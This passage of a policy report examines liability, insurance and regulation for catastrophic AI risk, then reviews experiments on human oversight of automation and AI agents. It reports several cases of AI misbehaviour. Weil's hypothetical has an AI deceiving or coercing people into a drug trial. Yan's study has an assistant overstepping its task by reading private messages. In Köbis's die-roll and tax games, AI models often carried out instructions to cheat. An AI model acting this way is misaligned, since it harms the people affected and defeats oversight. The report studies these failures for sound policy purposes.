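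It is also unclear how many AI companies are judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions at the time and could have paid, but several AI start-ups probably could not. To Trout, the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders seem to be bigger problems than a lack of assets. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is plausible, but it is a guess about two people. Almost no company could pay for a harm of a trillion dollars.

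The model also treats a company as one person. Trout observes that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If the yearly risk is 1%, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the catastrophe. The chief executive may therefore be better off taking the risk, even if the company must pay for all the harm.

### Strict liability or negligence

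In Shavell's model, a negligence rule can deter companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause better than strict liability can. Suppose the precaution costs $80 million instead of $200 million. Under strict liability, buying it lowers the company's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would spend $80 million to save $50 million, and it declines. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so buying the precaution saves the whole $100 million, and the company buys it.

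This works only if courts can tell what reasonable care was. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that they often can with AI. He explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that under current American law "don't build it" does not count. If the company thinks plaintiffs have only a one-in-four chance of proving negligence, its expected payment without the precaution falls to $25 million, so it again declines to take the precaution.

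Negligence can also make it profitable to run a system that nobody should run. Suppose the system earns $400 million a year, and a company with ample assets takes the original $200 million precaution, leaving it with $200 million. The remaining 0.5% risk costs the public an expected $500 million a year, but the company does not have to pay for that harm because it was careful. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would expect to lose $300 million a year and would not deploy the system.

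This is the main economic argument for strict liability, and it applies well to AI agents because the number of copies a company runs can matter as much as how carefully it runs each one. A model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability on the developers of the most powerful models. But the argument holds only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. If the company had only $10 billion in assets, it would run the system without the precaution and expect to make $300 million.

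*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) makes an economic case against strict liability. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, the public pays for both, because companies pass the cost on in their prices. Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. How much worse depends on how often health insurers recover their payments from the liable company, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs. The objection is more persuasive for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude.

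### Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

If a company could never pay for a catastrophe, a court might collect some of the money before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts do this by awarding punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets out the calculation and imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. A system that would do this might have done something far more harmful, and its developers could not have been sure that it wouldn't. The developers would pay for the patients' injuries and for a share of the worse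 outcomes they had risked.

In the example above, the company cannot pay the last $90 billion of the catastrophe. At a 1% annual risk, it therefore escapes liability for $900 million a year of expected harm. Suppose related but smaller accidents happen in 10% of years. To recover the $900 million on average, a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. If the precaution also halves the risk of these smaller accidents, the company saves 5% of $9 billion, or $450 million a year, on top of the original $50 million. Its total saving of $500 million equals society's, so the company now buys the precaution.

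Weil's general formula for the punitive damages in one plaintiff's case is

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for, here $900 million. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensation the company should have expected to pay. If each smaller accident injures one plaintiff and does $100 million of damage, CP is $100 million and CT is 10% of that, or $10 million. CP ÷ CT is then 10, so S is $900 million × 10, or $9 billion.

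The last ratio adjusts for how relevant the injury is to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes steps to prevent this kind of injury, and EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries the system causes. If halving the patients' expected injuries would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. The company therefore pays more for injuries whose prevention would do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

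The calculation assumes that an accident and a catastrophe never happen in the same year, because a company that has just paid $9 billion has little left for anything else. It also assumes that the company rebuilds its assets before the next accident or catastrophe, and that the frequency of small accidents tracks the risk of a catastrophe. If the company halves the frequency of accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, the court should double the award to $18 billion, which the company doesn't have. With $10 billion in assets, it can pay the full award only if accidents happen in at least 9% of years. If they are rarer, the company owes more than it has, which is the problem the remedy was supposed to solve.

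Weil accepts a version of this objection. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil writes that the method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots", smaller accidents that reveal the danger. Weil also concedes in an online discussion that companies might focus on eliminating the warnings and do little about the catastrophe. Giving heavy weight to EP is meant to discourage this, but a court would need to know how the two risks are related, which is the hardest part to estimate.

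Juries would have to estimate N as well. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues that these estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. That would be true if companies could pay any award, but random errors weaken deterrence when the largest awards are too big to collect. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $3 billion or $15 billion, which averages to the correct $9 billion. A company with $10 billion would pay either $3 billion or $10 billion, an average of only $6.5 billion.

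American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award here is 90 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that suitable small accidents may be hard to find, and that companies facing such unpredictable awards might spend more on lawyers than on safety.

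### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead require companies to insure against the harm before they deploy anything, as most American states require of drivers. If the company had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. An insurer that could check the precaution would offer the lower premium, so the company would pay for the precaution. The premium would also make the company consider whether the system was worth running.

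If the insurer cannot check whether a company takes care, it charges the same premium either way. Shavell shows that a fully insured company then has no financial reason to take any care, so compulsory insurance can make things worse. Without insurance, the company would at least risk its own $10 billion. Shavell says insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour. For AI agents, this suggests that an insurer could reward a spending cap or an automatic stop, but would find it harder to tell whether managers take their engineers' warnings seriously.

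Nobody sells $100 billion of cover. If the company bought $20 billion of cover from an insurer who could check whether it had taken the precaution, the precaution would save it $100 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses, still less than the $200 million it costs. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) points out that insurance requirements can also shut out small companies that ought to be allowed to operate.

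Insurers have particular trouble with losses that arrive together. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error, it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money in reserve. Insuring businesses in different countries does not help if they use the same model.

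Partly for this reason, insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions by April 2026. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. One insurer's proposed exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the main publisher of standard American policy wording confirmed that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents. Companies can buy specialist AI policies, but these cover at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the harm in the example.

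AI developers' contracts shift much of the remaining risk to their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A small company whose agent injures someone may therefore have no insurance, little claim against the developer and too little money to pay the victim. The company's leader is then the person most exposed, but may have had the least influence over how the agent behaves.

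Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insurance are exaggerated. Many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect specialist policies to grow as insurance against cyberattacks did, which now brings in $16.6 billion a year in the United States. They may well be right about everyday losses. Catastrophes are different because, according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* adds that insurers have no stable record of past AI disasters from which to set a price.

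A large insurance market would not necessarily make anyone more careful. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, is more hopeful, but only if governments require catastrophe cover and it comes from a specialist insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly.

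### What nuclear power did instead

American insurers would not cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s at any price the utilities could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about any remaining harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the most insurance available to the industry.

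The scheme makes it easier for victims to claim. After the most serious accidents, operators give up the defence that they were careful, which makes their liability close to strict. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) explains that in 1988 Congress also replaced all claims under state law with a single federal claim. Victims of an AI agent working in forty countries have nothing comparable. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Europe's main nuclear treaty, the Paris Convention, divides the cost into three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands and €300 million from the member states together.

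A cap weakens deterrence, though. If the company in the example belonged to a pool like the American one, with its system counted as one reactor, it would be responsible for about $660 million through its own policy and its contribution. The precaution would save it at most about $3 million a year. The government once sold operators additional protection for a fee, but Trout notes that the fee depended only on the reactor's maximum power, so operators of well-run and badly run reactors of the same size paid the same amount.

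Reactor operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions. Each operator also pays for the others' accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute that inspects their plants. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar idea, "shared residual liability", under which AI companies would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. This could give the companies a reason to care about each other's safety, provided they were willing to let competitors inspect their systems.

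The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and a reactor accident happens in one place. CSIS doubts that the nuclear liability scheme could work for AI without major changes, because one faulty model could cause losses in thousands of unrelated businesses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If 10,000 customers of one model lose money in the same week, the amount the insurer owes may depend on whether a court treats the losses as one incident or 10,000.

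### Paying victims without finding fault

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests that no-fault funds could compensate people harmed by AI agents. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a small tax on each dose. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund could quickly pay someone whose insurance an agent had wrongly cancelled, without either side hiring an expert in machine learning.

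If every company pays the same levy into a compensation fund however safe its system is, the fund does nothing to encourage precautions. It may also leave nobody to explain what happened, because the office that pays the victim has no reason to question the company's chief executive. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by letting the fund investigate accidents and reclaim its money from careless companies, although that would bring back some of the delay that the fund avoids.

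Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme that charges developers according to risk. A public agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed on how likely each one is. The survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted, which is supposed to make honesty the best strategy. Each developer would then pay a fee before training a powerful model.

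In the example, a yearly fee for the uncovered harm would be $900 million, and the precaution would cut it to $450 million. That $450 million reduction, plus the $50 million of its own money that the company expects to keep, again makes a saving of $500 million, but this time no smaller accident has to happen first. The table compares the schemes using the same company, catastrophe and $200 million precaution.

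| Scheme | Company's yearly saving from the precaution | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $50 million | $90 billion |
| Strict liability with Weil's punitive damages | $500 million | $90 billion |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance, insurer can check the precaution | $150 million | $70 billion |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check | $50 million | $70 billion |
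| Nuclear-style pool with a $16 billion cap | About $3 million | $84 billion, unless the government helps |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Nothing | Whatever the fund cannot pay |
| Government scheme with a risk-based fee | $500 million | Nothing, if the government can pay |

Only the punitive damages and the risk-based fee would persuade the company to spend $200 million. Both require somebody to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A survey can make experts report their beliefs honestly, but they may still not know the probability. If the true risk were 0.1% and the precaution halved it, expected harm would fall by only $50 million, and the company would be right not to spend the $200 million.

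### The value of being able to stop

Trout accepts that governments could not pay for human extinction either, so for the very worst risks the fee would work only as a tax. Money also cannot truly remedy many smaller harms. In a 1974 article on whether to develop wild land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice brings an additional loss when better information is expected, because whoever makes the choice can no longer use that information. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping the choice open.

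Suppose an AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it is dangerous and will cause a loss of 50 in the second period. Everyone will learn whether it is dangerous just before that period starts. The expected values are:

- **Deploy it irreversibly:** 10 + 10 − (0.3 × 50) = 5
- **Wait, then deploy it only if it is safe:** 0.7 × 10 = 7
- **Deploy it now with a working off switch:** 10 + (0.7 × 10) = 17

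A leader who only compares deploying the system with never deploying it will go ahead, because deploying is worth 5 and never deploying is worth nothing. That leader will miss that waiting is better. The off switch is better still. It adds 12 to the value of deploying at once, so it is worth up to 12.

If a judgment-proof company can lose at most 10, deploying irreversibly is worth 10 + 10 − (0.3 × 10) = 17 to it, the same as deploying with the switch. It would therefore pay nothing for a switch that is worth 12 to society. So companies with few assets have too little reason to keep their systems reversible, as well as too little reason to make them safe.

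In this example, deploying with a switch is better than waiting as long as the switch works at least one time in six. If the loss were 500 instead of 50, the switch would have to work at least 93% of the time. Both figures assume that people learn of the danger before the harm occurs. With a system that completes thousands of actions a minute, the harm may be the first sign of danger, in which case even a perfect switch would be no use.

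Waiting also helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the danger shows up only when people use the system, a year's delay may reveal nothing. A small trial can be a good compromise. Suppose a company deploys the system at a tenth of its full scale and cannot withdraw it, but learns from the trial whether it is dangerous. If the benefit and the loss both shrink to a tenth, the plan is worth 6.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. This approach is reasonable for customer refunds but bad for anything where a single copy of the system could do the full damage.

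In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used option value, the value of keeping a choice open, to argue for spending more to avoid irreversible harm. Sunstein also stressed that precautions can be irreversible. If a medical system is delayed by a year, the patients it would have saved in that year die. Option value therefore does not always favour delay.

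### Acting before the harm

Courts find it hard to put a price on some irreversible harms. Weil notes in the AXRP interview that American damages for a death mostly leave out what the person's life was worth to that person. A company that pays every judgment in full may therefore still pay less than the harm it caused. After a large enough disaster, there may be no plaintiffs or no courts. For harms like these, the law has to rely more on measures that apply before the harm occurs.

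An injunction is a court order that requires or forbids an action. It avoids the problem of collecting money, and some plaintiffs are already seeking injunctions against AI developers. But American courts usually grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, and a catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance does not meet that standard, even if its expected cost is $1 billion a year. An injunction is more promising once a system has started to do damage that a judge can see.

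Under prior approval, a regulator can refuse permission without showing that harm is likely, for example because nobody has tested the off switch. In the option-value model, requiring approval makes companies wait, so its benefit depends on what the regulator learns during the delay. Shavell similarly argues that safety rules are only as good as the authority's knowledge. Weil doubts that governments can match the expertise of the leading AI companies, and prefers liability partly because it leaves those companies to work out what is safe. When harm is irreversible, Weil's doubt seems a better reason to give regulators access to the companies' experts than to do without approval.

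Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, especially prison, for people who would not be careful if they had only their assets to lose. How well such a penalty deters them depends heavily on what it punishes. Suppose a chief executive faces prison only if the catastrophe happens. Buying the $200 million precaution lowers her yearly risk of prison from 1% to 0.5%, which she may hardly notice. Now suppose the law punishes her for running the system without the precaution, and inspectors catch half of those who do. Buying it lowers her risk from 50% to zero, a change 100 times as large, and a court can convict her before a catastrophe happens.

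Prison can also make leaders too cautious. A chief executive who could go to prison for any bad outcome, but who receives only a small part of the benefit when a system works, may refuse to deploy systems that society should want. Punishing her only for failing to take a precaution largely avoids this, because she can take the precaution, deploy the system and stay out of prison.

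## Experiments on supervising fast machines and on assigning blame

The economic models assume that people take more care when they expect to pay for a harm or go to prison for it. These penalties reduce harm only if people's care makes a difference, if blame falls on the people whose care matters most, and if expecting blame changes what they do. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these conditions in experiments, mostly with students and paid online participants.

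### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers have long studied drivers of partly automated cars as supervisors of fast machines. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. The car drove itself while they watched it or read a newspaper, and occasionally asked them to take back control. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

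None of these requests was urgent, so the slowest times are little guide to emergencies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a research review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover times that averaged 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another 1,143 takeovers, from four manufacturers, took an average of only 1.14 seconds.

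Even a takeover in 1.14 seconds can be too slow. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their automated steering could not handle. As the cars drifted toward the edge of their lane, they warned the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving it. A driver watching the road might have reacted earlier, but the warning would not have helped. The tests covered only two cars and a handful of scenarios, so they cannot establish how common such late warnings are. An AI agent that takes 1,000 actions a second would complete about 2,700 of them in the average takeover time.

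### Automation bias

People can also be poor supervisors when they have plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students who had only the instruments responded correctly to 97% of the events. Students who also had a computer aid caught only 59% of the events that the aid missed, although their instruments worked perfectly.

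Governments have made human supervision a standard safeguard. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by saying that someone checks its output. They also shift responsibility from the agency's leaders, who chose the algorithm, to the frontline staff who use it.

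Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This proposal is based on a review of policies and earlier research, not a new experiment. Much of that research concerns software that gives an official a score or a recommendation. An AI agent also acts, so experiments in which people approve an agent's actions are more relevant here.

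### Approving an AI agent's actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned job, such as booking an airport ride, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the job and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

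Some approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. But about a third of the group also let the assistant read their private messages and recent bank transactions.

A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. Good flagging is therefore not enough, because people may approve actions that were correctly flagged. In the earlier example of a system making 86.4 million decisions a day, at most a tenth of the errors reached a reviewer. If those reviewers did no better than Yan's participants, they would stop at most about one error in twenty.

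The last group wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, participants chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. These rules are a form of advance limit, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The few "never" rules stopped every unrequested action they covered. The result is therefore weak evidence against advance limits and better evidence that people avoid setting firm ones. It comes from a simulation with no real money or messages, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

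Programmers who check code written by an AI agent have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and participants moved on only when they were satisfied. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the mistake, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

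Participants who fixed a hidden mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time was probably spent making the repair. A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

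Approval requests also lose their effect when there are too many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in responses to an American government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since users may only be tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Incident reports cannot show the failure rate, because users rarely file one when nothing goes wrong.

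Even an alert reviewer may be unable to judge an action, because the facts needed to judge it may lie outside the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, copying a customer list to a shared folder looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent has just made the folder public.

Human supervision can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. Blocking 60% of unwanted actions is also much better than blocking none. Organisations often make supervision manageable by limiting how long agents run on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems with nearly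 equal accuracy, in which people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. Over a million tasks, choosing the first system would mean 96,000 extra reviews, and the reviewers probably would not have made that choice.

### Why blaming the supervisor deters little

Suppose a supervisor will lose $100,000 if a serious error gets past her. If her full attention lowers the chance of this from 10% to 5%, it saves her an expected $5,000. If the machine is so fast that her full attention lowers the chance only to 9.9%, the expected saving is $100. A penalty of $5 million would in theory restore the incentive, but she would still miss almost every error, and few sensible people would take the job.

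The threat of blame could still do some good if it made supervisors refuse impossible jobs or complain about them. But a junior employee often has too much to lose by refusing. Penalizing the leader who sets the system's speed and the number of reviewers is therefore likely to prevent more harm, provided people are willing to do it.

### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some of the cars, one driver steered while a second monitored and could step in, and either driver could be a human or a machine. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death. For the machine, they sometimes rated the car and sometimes the company that made it.

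When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the first driver failed to swerve and the second failed to correct this, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows the difference in each study.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
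| 2 | 382 online workers | A similar description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The direction of the difference is consistent, but the difference is small in the most representative sample, where human and machine both scored between 65 and 70. Americans in general therefore seem quite willing to blame the car or its maker as well as the driver.

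In the second study, the machine side scored 75.6 when a fully automated car failed to swerve. It scored 59.5 when the machine made the same error but a human monitor also failed to correct it. A company can therefore expect less blame if it assigns a person to watch the machine, even if that person can do little. Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone." The crash scenarios did not vary in how much time the monitor had, so they cannot show whether people would excuse someone who had half a second.

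Some research seems to conflict with this finding. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, cite experiments in which people blamed a human monitoring an AI system less than they blamed a human in an all-human team. Both findings can be true, because the monitor may get more blame than the machine but less than she would have with a human partner.

Feier and colleagues ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles, and one of the answers determined whether a stranger received a bonus. They could use their own answer or delegate the task, either to another participant (76 people had this option) or to an equally accurate algorithm (73 people). The stranger could then raise or cut the participant's pay by up to €4.

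In the algorithm group, strangers added €0.85 on average when the participant's own answer was wrong, but €1.30 when the participant had delegated and the algorithm was wrong. In the group that could delegate to a person, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The algorithm result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues tested each group separately without reporting a direct test of whether machines gave more protection than people did, so the finding is suggestive at best. Participants did not exploit it either. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be chance.

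People may also blame a company less when its software causes harm. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Participants were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced.

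Taking a machine's advice may protect people from blame less than letting the machine act. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants judged people who had made selfish choices after receiving advice. They considered those who had followed an AI system more responsible than those who had followed a human, but punished both groups equally. An executive who asks an AI system whether to close a factory still makes the decision, while one who lets AI agents manage the closures can say that the agents chose.

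Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who delegated an unfair decision to someone else shifted blame to that person, who in one case had no real power. So people do not seem to blame leaders automatically. They tend to blame an operator who could have stepped in and did not. They put more blame on the company when no human was supervising, or when the machine overrode a human who was doing the right thing. No participants in these experiments were asked to divide blame among an operator, a manager, a chief executive and a developer in the same case, so how they would divide it is still largely a guess.

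### Answering for the process or the outcome

Blaming the right person may not improve what they do. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that having to justify a decision makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions. They must know about it before they make up their minds, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear, because they tend to say it if they do. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached the decision. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

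Many of the people a chief executive answers to do not meet these conditions. Investors, for example, seldom hide that they want growth. A parliamentary inquiry that starts after a disaster may hear little more than a well-prepared defence, although the prospect of an inquiry could still make other leaders more careful.

Accountability can reduce automation bias. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task again and told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation bias errors. Extra effort could help them because they had reliable instruments and enough time to read them. A driver with half a second's warning does not have that time, even if she expects to answer for the crash.

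Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who had put money into a failing product were less inclined to put in more if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out. Judging the decision process also helps someone who has to admit that a deployment is going badly, because a leader who expects to be judged only on the result may keep the system running in the hope that it recovers.

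A larger and longer experiment, reported by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues in 2017, gives more support to judging outcomes. More than a thousand volunteers forecast world events for ten months, and the researchers randomly made them answerable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. Answering for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge with others. Answering for both kept part of each advantage.

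The forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right. A leader whose agents process millions of refunds gets similar feedback, so it makes sense to judge her partly by the error rate. Rare catastrophes provide much less feedback. A company with a 1% yearly risk of one has a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years, and a company with half that risk has a 95% chance, so ten years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence of which company was more careful. For risks like these, a forum has to examine how leaders decided to take them, even though this may encourage some leaders to produce impressive paperwork.

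### Vague goals and dishonest results

Leaders who expect to answer for a machine's conduct can also give it vague instructions, so that nobody can say they asked for anything wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when a machine lets them do this. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each spot they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while ten false sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it. The table gives the share of participants who were honest with each method, and each share was almost the same in two studies.

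| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate, which about half did. Köbis and colleagues think most people avoid explicit lies because they do not want to see themselves as liars. A dial lets them profit from false reports without spelling out any of them. Turning a dial towards profit and reporting a four as a six both earn the participant money for rolls that never happened. Turning the dial is less clearly dishonest, so one can object that the table compares unlike acts, but that ambiguity is what makes the dial attractive.

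Another study had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked the machine to cheat about as often as they asked the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked the machine to cheat only slightly more often. So the evidence does not show that people generally make more dishonest requests of machines when the instructions take the same form.

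The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's own instructions worked better than a general reminder about fairness, but a company would have to anticipate each kind of cheating to write such bans.

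These results matter for leaders because leaders mostly set goals. A chief executive might tell a department to cut refund costs by a fifth and leave the method to others. Some employees would object that they could only do this by rejecting valid claims, which would warn her what the target involves. An AI agent that simply complies removes both that resistance and the warning. The executive may not have wanted anyone cheated and can truthfully say she never ordered it, so guilty intent would be hard to prove. An objective standard like the one Ayres and Balkin propose would avoid some of this difficulty.

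A more direct remedy is to require leaders to specify what an agent must not do to meet a target, much as Baum and colleagues suggest with their normative agenda. A forum could then ask to see those instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, so a company that keeps its instructions and logs may find it harder to avoid blame by setting a vague target than it would with human staff.

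### Chief executives, courts and catastrophes

The temptation in the die-roll game was 25 cents. A chief executive may have millions at stake, and may also have lawyers, insurance and a board that wants results. These differences could make executives more careful than the participants, or more willing to leave their goals vague. The experiments do not show which, because none of them studied chief executives as a group, and people who reach that position may have unusual attitudes to risk.

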